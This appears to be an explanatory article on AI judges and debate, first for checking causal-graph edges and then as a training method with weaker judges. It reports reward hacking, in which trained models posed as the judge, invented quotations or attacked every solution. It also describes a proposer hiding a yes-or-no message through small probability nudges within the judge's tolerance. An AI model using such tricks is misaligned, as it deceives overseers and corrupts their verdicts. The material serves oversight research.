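If only 5 of the 20 edges were right, the judge working alone would keep on average 4.5 right edges and 6 wrong ones, a precision of 43%. The invented 40% rate of accepting wrong edges is plausible because it matches the rate at which the models tested by Kumar and colleagues mistook indirect effects for direct ones. The 90% rate of accepting right edges is more optimistic, since even the larger models in that study found on average only 48 to 83% of the true edges, depending on the graph.

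### Why a good rate per edge does not certify the graph

At 95% accuracy per edge, a graph of 20 edges has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of being entirely right if the errors are independent. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 99.7% accuracy per edge. The 36% is not a forecast for any particular graph, because errors may occur together. In the extreme case where the edges are either all right or all wrong, the chance is 95%.

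The judges in the example do much worse. Even with the useful critic, they have about a 3.5% chance (0.9¹⁵ × 0.7⁵) of getting all 20 verdicts right. The loop has a 24% chance of surviving the verdicts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3), so the program has to run again afterward.

But not every error matters to the analyst. Once the arrow from kidney disease to weight is gone, accepting the other four wrong arrows would at most lead the analyst to adjust for LDL cholesterol unnecessarily, which does little harm here. Wrongly rejecting the arrow from age to diabetes would be worse. The graph would no longer show age as a common cause of diabetes and heart disease, so an analyst who followed it would attribute some of age's effect on heart disease to diabetes.

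In *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019) suggest testing whether results hold after changes to the edges that reviewers trust least. The analyst can start by removing or reversing each doubtful arrow and checking whether this changes the list of variables to adjust for. The much-debated HDL arrow makes no difference to that list.

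### The 25 pairs nobody proposed

None of the three judges could find the missing arrow from smoking to diabetes, because they saw only the proposed edges. CDC's web page *Smoking and Diabetes* describes smoking as one cause of type 2 diabetes and says smokers are 30 to 40% more likely to develop it. Smoking may cause diabetes partly by increasing belly fat, but CDC's *Diabetes and Smoking* also mentions nicotine raising blood sugar and chemicals causing inflammation. The graph has no variable for either of these last two routes, so a direct arrow is justified.

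Without it, the graph does not show smoking as a common cause of diabetes and heart disease, so the analyst has no reason to adjust for smoking. Suppose 20% of people smoke, smoking raises the risk of diabetes from 10% to 13.5% and the risk of heart disease from 10% to 20%, and diabetes has no effect on the heart. Heart disease would still be slightly more common among people with diabetes (12.5%) than among others (11.9%). This bias is small, but a stronger common cause would produce a larger one.

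The critic should therefore check for omissions in a separate turn, going through the 25 unlinked pairs one by one. An open request to look for gaps would probably work less well, especially since *AbsenceBench* found that models have more trouble when fewer things are missing.

Such a turn can also make the graph worse. The 25 pairs allow 50 possible arrows, of which only 3 are correct. The models that Kumar and colleagues tested wrongly accepted 28.2% of arrows between variables with no such causal link. A critic with that error rate would suggest about 13 false arrows. If the critic also found all 3 correct ones, a judge that accepted 90% of correct suggestions and 30% of false ones would add 2.7 correct arrows and 4 false ones. The turn reduces the number of errors only if the judge accepts fewer than about one in five of the false suggestions.

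Offering "no direct edge" as an explicit third answer is not a reliable fix. When Kumar and colleagues tried it on their largest graph, the share of unlinked pairs given an arrow ranged from 13.2% to 91.0% across models.

Data can provide a stricter test. In *CauScientist* (2026), a model kept suggesting plausible changes to a graph already one edit from the correct one, and a statistical check rejected them. The system in *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* reconsiders a missing arrow only if the model strongly supports it, and adds it only if a score based partly on the data is high enough.

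Tennant and colleagues recommend the opposite default, which is to assume an arrow between any two variables unless there is a reason to leave it out. An arrow allows for an effect of any size, while a missing arrow asserts that there is none. An error count gives a missing arrow and an extra one equal weight, but a missing arrow is often worse when choosing which variables to adjust for. A practical compromise is to first examine the pairs that involve diabetes or heart disease. Only 7 of the 25 pairs do, including the pair of smoking and diabetes.

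Checking the pairs will not reveal a variable that is missing from the graph, such as family history. Adding one would create ten new pairs to check.

### Counting the calls

Each argued edge takes one call for the critique and two for the judge, which reads the arguments in both orders. An edge counts as accepted only if the judge accepts it both times. Arguing all 20 edges takes 60 calls.

Arguing only uncertain edges is cheaper. Suppose the system picks six: the three in the loop, the arrows from HDL cholesterol to heart disease and from LDL cholesterol to diabetes, and the one from exercise to HDL cholesterol. Three of these are wrong. With the useful critic, the options compare as follows:

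| Procedure | Calls | Right edges kept | Wrong edges kept | Remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone reads every edge once | 20 | 13.5 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Argue all 20 | 60 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Argue six, keep the other 14 as proposed | 18 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| Argue six, judge alone reads the other 14 | 32 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

The 18-call version makes almost as few errors as the 60-call version because the judge doesn't review the other 14 edges, so it can't reject correct ones among them. But the 18-call version also keeps more wrong edges, so its precision is only 84%.

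The result depends on picking the right six edges. A random six would contain 1.5 wrong edges on average, and the remaining errors would rise to 7.4. Finding the uncertain edges can also take more model calls than it saves. Asking about each edge in five wordings to see where the answers differ would take 100 calls, more than debating every edge. The program found the three loop edges without any model calls.

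An omission turn would add 57 calls, with one call for each of the 25 pairs and two readings for each of 16 suggested arrows.

### The record and the expert

Published causal graphs rarely come with reasons. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from four journals. Only 15% cited evidence for their edges, and about 70% gave no indication of what the edges were based on. A debate produces most of the necessary record anyway. For the HDL edge, it might look like this:

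| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Arrow | HDL cholesterol level → heart disease |
| Evidence for | Observational odds ratio of 0.62; laboratory studies; one genetic study that describes HDL as protective |
| Evidence against | Genetic odds ratio of 0.93; failed drug trials |
| Source check | Software found the quoted figures in the cited texts |
| Verdict | Rejected in both orders, confidence 75 |
| Reverse arrow | Not argued |
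| Effect on the analysis | None; the variables to adjust for stay the same |
| Versions | Models, prompts and date |
| Status | Open, for an expert |

Ferguson and colleagues have reviewers test every edge in both directions. For each direction, the reviewers ask whether the timing is possible, whether the effect is plausible, whether any theory supports it, and whether the outcome would be different if everyone had the supposed cause than if nobody did. They keep the answers in a log for publication. The log also needs an entry for each unlinked pair, giving the reason for leaving out the arrow.

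When the judge's confidence falls below a threshold, a person can decide the case instead. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a way to set the threshold so that the verdicts above it agree with people's at a chosen rate. On one set of chatbot comparisons, the method guaranteed over 80% agreement while the judge decided almost 80% of the cases. Agreement with people is a weaker standard for causal arrows than for chatbot comparisons, because people can share a mistaken belief about what causes what.

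In this example, the expert should receive:

- the three arrows in the loop, with a request for measurement dates;
- the HDL edge, because the evidence conflicts and the variable may need a better definition, although this can wait because it does not affect the analysis;
- any edge on which the judge's two readings disagree;
- the missing arrow from smoking to diabetes, and any other change that would alter what the analyst adjusts for;
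- a random sample of the confident verdicts, including rejections.

The expert should work from the list of pairs as well as the drawing. When Tennant and colleagues extracted data from published graphs, their first count of the variables or arrows was wrong for 39% of the graphs. Experts also overlook problems. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors and about the same share of the omissions.

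## Relying on the verdict: training, and models stronger than the judge

The analyst in the diabetes example uses each verdict once, to decide whether an arrow stays in the graph. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a training method in which the verdict becomes a reward. If only outputs that survive an attack are rewarded, the model should learn to produce outputs with nothing wrong in them. But whenever the judge accepts a bad output, the reward trains the model to produce more like it.

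In reinforcement learning, a model gives several answers to a question, a judge or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the scores come from another AI model. This lets developers train on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as summarising a long document. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit errors in the scoring, so its reward keeps rising while its work gets worse.

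Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the 2018 proposal and now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, gave an example from the game of Go in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A program trained to beat one opponent of fixed strength soon finds moves that work only against that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A judge that never changes during training is like that opponent. Debate adds a critic that can improve along with the model, so a trick that works on the judge may stop working once the critic has learned to point it out.

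### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published the fullest test of this idea so far. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems similar to those in a US high-school competition. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. This setup imitates a company using its previous model to supervise the training of its next one.

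They compared three kinds of training:

1. Without a critic, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct.
2. With a critic, a copy of the same model first wrote a short critique, and the judge read both.
3. With true answers, a program compared the final answer with the known one. This shows roughly what a perfect judge would achieve.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If it voted to accept the solution six times, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The model learned from playing both roles. In the first two kinds of training, the experimenters used the true answers only to measure the results, because debate is meant for tasks where nobody knows the true answers.

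They measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing:

MCC = (ab − fg) / √((a + f)(a + g)(b + f)(b + g))

Here a is the number of right outputs accepted, b the number of wrong outputs rejected, f the number of false acceptances and g the number of false rejections. The judge in the first section's table, who was correct in 84 of 100 cases, would score 0.43.

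Without a critic, this score fell steadily while the model's reward rose. Accuracy climbed at first and then declined. With a critic, the judge's score held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks themselves differed less:

| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Without a critic | 72.6% |
| With a critic | 74.7% |
| With true answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they call this figure overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. The 77.3% comes from a single training run, whereas there were three runs without a critic and four with one.

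They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two extra points, and with good reason. To stop training at the 72.6% peak, a developer would have to know when accuracy had started to fall, which requires knowing the true answers. Without them, the developer would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model.

Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or as an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed. With a critic, the model still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but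 it did not develop the same tricks.

Such tricks may also generalise easily. When the team trained on a fifth of the problems, the model without a critic increased its reward from the judge faster, and most of that gain carried over to new problems. Gains from training on true answers carried over less well. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weakness is much the same whatever the question, while mathematical skill is more specific. Training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could therefore affect the model's behaviour on many others.

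Debate training was slower because the team had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles in balance, and only half of each batch of examples improved the model's solutions. Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than asking it to judge one at a time, and making the model write numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

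### What the critic learns

The critic earns a reward by persuading the judge, so it can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and a penalty for exceeding them. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the model's accuracy stayed stable. The team thinks players trained by debate will hack the judge unless something restrains them. A tight word limit also stops an honest critic from explaining a subtle error.

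The word limit restrained the critic much more than its instructions did. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution, but after training both critics behaved the same way. Early in training, they often conceded that a solution was correct. By the end they rarely did, and instead pointed out steps the solution had skipped or quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The advice to let a critic agree therefore applies to one-off checks, because in training a critic that loses reward by agreeing will learn not to agree.

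To find out what was holding the critic back, the team then trained it on fixed solutions with the true answers available. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for its own verdicts, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too hard to persuade.

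The task may have made persuasion harder than necessary. In the theory of debate, a single false step decides the outcome, but here the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. Even after a critic found such a step, the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

Rebuttals added nothing measurable when Elasky and colleagues checked finished outputs, but they did help in training when the judge was weak enough. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to make up quotations from the solution and falsely claim that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply brought accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique. However, the proposer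 learned to use capital letters and accusations in its replies. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference.

The team also told the proposer to give wrong answers on purpose. At first it obeyed, and sometimes even wrote in its solution that it was supposed to be wrong. Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to earn the reward than defending a deliberate mistake. The researchers call this a mild test, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal that a model acquired in training and learned to hide.

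### A rival experiment in which the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy also rose but the critic learned to exploit the judge. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In one version of the debate, the critic spoke once. A longer version added a reply from the proposer and a second turn for the critic.

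Proposers trained by debate were more accurate than those trained by consultancy and less accurate than those trained on true answers, as the team had predicted. But in the longer version, the judge became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. It often called the solution correct in its first turn and then attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer.

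The proposer could keep improving because this kind of training compares several answers to the same question. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and later, under the critic's influence, accepts only 40% and 10%. It now rejects most right answers, but its acceptance rate is still 30 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The verdicts can therefore remain useful as rewards after they have become useless for deciding which outputs to accept, which would be a problem for a developer who planned to use the trained critic to check outputs afterwards.

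The two teams explain the judge's decline differently. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, because the critic gained only when the judge rejected a solution and always had the last word. They expect the same problem with other models, and suggest simultaneous closing statements or a penalty when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. Kenton and colleagues blame the model Wells's team started with, which could already solve and check most of the easier MATH problems. They think this led Wells's team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton's team started with a model that still had a lot to learn in both roles.

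The rules cannot fully explain the difference, since the Google DeepMind critic also gained only from rejections and also spoke last. Its word limit is a more likely cause. The critic in the experiment by Wells and colleagues could write up to 768 tokens per turn, which is several hundred words. The judge's strength probably mattered too. The Google DeepMind critic began to invent quotations when the team weakened the judge, and when Wells and colleagues used Qwen itself as the judge, its verdicts got worse more slowly than Llama's. The Google DeepMind team also varied the word limit, but neither team reported results with a different starting model, so it is unclear how much the starting model contributed. The results from Wells and colleagues also come from a single random seed.

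An experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026) raises doubts about whether the critic needs to learn. They imitated training with less compute by generating many outputs and keeping those the judge rated highest. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the judges were weaker models, and the tasks were programming, coloured-grid puzzles and formal proofs. When selection led to overfitting to the judge, adding rounds of debate reduced the overfitting. But optimising the critic along with the proposer had no measurable benefit over using a fixed critic.

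This seems to conflict with preliminary runs in which Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than having no critic. Both results could be right. Selection can only find tricks that the model already uses occasionally, and a fixed critic may be able to answer those. Real training can gradually develop tricks that the original model would almost never have tried, such as posing as the judge in nearly every solution. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same task. That comparison matters because the main argument for training by debate is that the critic keeps up with the proposer.

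Earlier work on training debaters instead tested whether judges became more accurate. An attempt in 2023 produced no significant improvement, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported one in 2024. Both experiments used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY and made the debaters defend wrong answers half the time, so they could not show whether debate improves the answers a model chooses to give.

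In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran a first trial of prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol in which the critic estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. They trained language models to play it on questions about long texts and report that the incentives were misaligned, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### As the gap between model and judge grows

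The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment was only somewhat weaker than the model it supervised. It could solve about 67% of the problems, compared with about 75% for the best debate-trained model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines what happens as the gap widens. The study had weaker models supervise stronger ones in four games and measured how success depended on each side's general ability.

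Ability was measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of different chatbots. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. Under its standard formula, a 400-point lead means the stronger side should win about 91% of the time.

The study then modelled a chain of supervision, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Smaller steps are easier to supervise, but they make the chain longer and give it more places to fail. If a chain had four steps and each succeeded 85% of the time, all four would succeed only 52% of the time. An early failure is especially harmful because an untrustworthy model then supervises the next one.

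*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* gives a success rate of 51.7% for the debate game at a total gap of 400 points. The rates are 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which some players hide their roles, 10.0% for a game about backdoors in computer code, and 9.4% for Wargames. All four rates fall further as the supervised system gets stronger. If the chances were the same over a second gap of 400 points, debate would succeed across both gaps about 27% of the time.

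These numbers are extrapolated from curves fitted to simple games. They don't show that debate is better than other methods, because success means something different in each game. A real training programme could also add safeguards that the games leave out. But a success rate near one half is far too low for supervising a system that could do serious damage, and showing that real debates are much safer than the simple debate game would take strong evidence.

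*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* states that more capable debaters can make the judge's work easier, but only if their ability to refute arguments grows along with their ability to make them. They would then expose each other's mistakes more reliably, and the judge's verdicts would improve. Obfuscated arguments are one case where this condition fails, because two very capable debaters may both be unable to find the flaw.

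### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, with its assumptions stated so that others can challenge them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025) set out what such an argument would need if a company relied on debate. They conclude that debate could solve outer alignment, which means making the training reward favour the behaviour people want, but only in combination with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input.

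An exploration guarantee is an assurance that training has tried enough strategies. A model learns only from what it tries, so training can't reward an honest argument that the debater never makes, even if it would have won, or an objection that the critic never raises, even if it would have exposed a lie. The theorems about honest play apply to debaters that have already found the best strategies.

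Kenton and colleagues ran a related check, matching each version of their model against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of training, the model was no longer improving consistently in either role. This shows that the players had stopped learning, but not that they had found the best strategies. Two results suggest they hadn't: accuracy levelled off below what the same model achieved with true answers, and the critic could recognise errors it had not learned to explain convincingly.

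The problem of obfuscated arguments remains unsolved in general. The newer protocols handle such arguments only when the argument still holds if its parts contain small errors. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said there was still no good solution. Irving also argued that the problem can affect any method in which models help to supervise themselves, not just debate, because a model may be good at finding evidence for a claim and bad at finding evidence against it.

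Debate depends on good human input, which brings back the weaknesses of human judges, such as being swayed by length and jargon. Training makes these weaknesses more dangerous because the debaters get thousands of chances to find them. An AI judge that imitates people will learn their mistakes as well as their sound judgments.

Even a good reward does not guarantee good behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Irving gave 80,000 Hours the example of Sparrow, an early DeepMind chatbot. The team had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they later trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions properly but would write racist poems. Newer models may generalise better, but Irving thinks companies should not count on it. Debate training has so far succeeded mainly on problems with clear answers, but companies would need it most for open-ended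 research and value judgments.

### Correct verdicts with side effects

Even a debater that wins honestly can influence a judge in unintended ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are usually many truthful ways to win an argument, and the debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. For example, a debater correctly defending a computer program could pick true examples that also make one supplier's software look good. The judge would reach the right verdict about the program and come away with a favourable view of the supplier.

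Holland and colleagues prove a narrower result about the 2023 protocol in which the proposer writes out every step. Where a step involves chance or human judgment, the judge overturns the proposer's estimated probability only if it is wrong by more than a set amount. A proposer can use this tolerance to send a hidden yes-or-no message by shifting every estimate slightly up for yes or slightly down for no.

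A single nudge conveys almost no information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose that every true probability is 50% and that the judge tolerates errors of up to 1 in 600, the published limit when small errors do not build up along the argument. A proposer that nudged 360,000 estimates up by almost that much would produce about 600 more ones than the expected 180,000. This excess is twice the typical random variation, so someone who knew what to look for could read the message with fair confidence. The proposer would still win the debate, and every estimate would be within the judge's tolerance.

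This result concerns information hidden in a transcript. It does not show that a debater can change a person's mind by framing true facts, although that worry motivates the work and the experiments on human judges make it plausible. Holland and colleagues propose that the critic also look at a moving window of recent steps and check whether the estimates keep erring in the same direction. This makes persistent nudging harder, but it requires more checking and does not rule out other hidden messages. A test that records only whether the verdict was correct would miss these effects. To detect them, a tester could also ask judges about related matters the debate was not supposed to settle, and compare their answers with those of judges who saw a different winning argument.

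### Yudkowsky and Irving on systems far beyond human ability

In August 2026, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent and long-standing pessimist about AI alignment, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Much of the debate was about scalable oversight, methods that try to keep supervision effective as models become more capable than their supervisors. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by predicting that aligning superhuman systems is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors." Irving signalled strong disagreement.

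Yudkowsky has elsewhere challenged people who want AI systems to help with alignment to name a simple principle that would justify trusting what those systems report. A large, complicated diagram would not satisfy him, because a mistake in it would be hard to spot. The principle would also have to explain how the method avoids "garbage in, garbage out". Applied to debate, the objection would be that training on flawed verdicts makes a model good at obtaining flawed verdicts, and that adding critics and rounds may only make the flaw harder to find. The safety case based on debate is exposed to this objection because it has several separate conditions, and the failure of any one could undermine it.

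Irving concedes much of this, telling 80,000 Hours that no method companies now use is certain to work at scale, and that nobody can yet prove these methods would work even in a simplified mathematical model. Present experiments are also weak evidence about superhuman debaters, because current models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning, while people can argue for hours and exchange dozens of points. Irving expects a kind of phase shift once models pass human level, and all existing evidence comes from before that point.

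Irving hopes that the outcome depends on where the process starts. If a model is close enough to good behaviour when it begins to help with its own supervision, it may keep steering its training in a good direction, and each stage would make the next one safer. If it starts too far away, or if the training method rewards bad behaviour in the long run, the errors will grow. The outcome would then depend partly on the training method, which researchers can study in advance. Irving wants them to build mathematical models of superhuman systems and run small experiments that each contain one expected obstacle, then show companies which methods fail and which don't.

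The history of obfuscated arguments partly supports both of them. Barnes and Christiano found the problem by having people debate physics, years before any model could debate well, so people can discover an obstacle before it appears in AI systems. Six years later, the problem still has no general solution. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years, which is less time than this one problem has already taken.

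For that reason, Irving also told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down AI development is now. Training methods that keep a model aligned may be two to ten times slower than those that don't. A company could use the slower methods during a coordinated pause, but would find that hard while racing its competitors.
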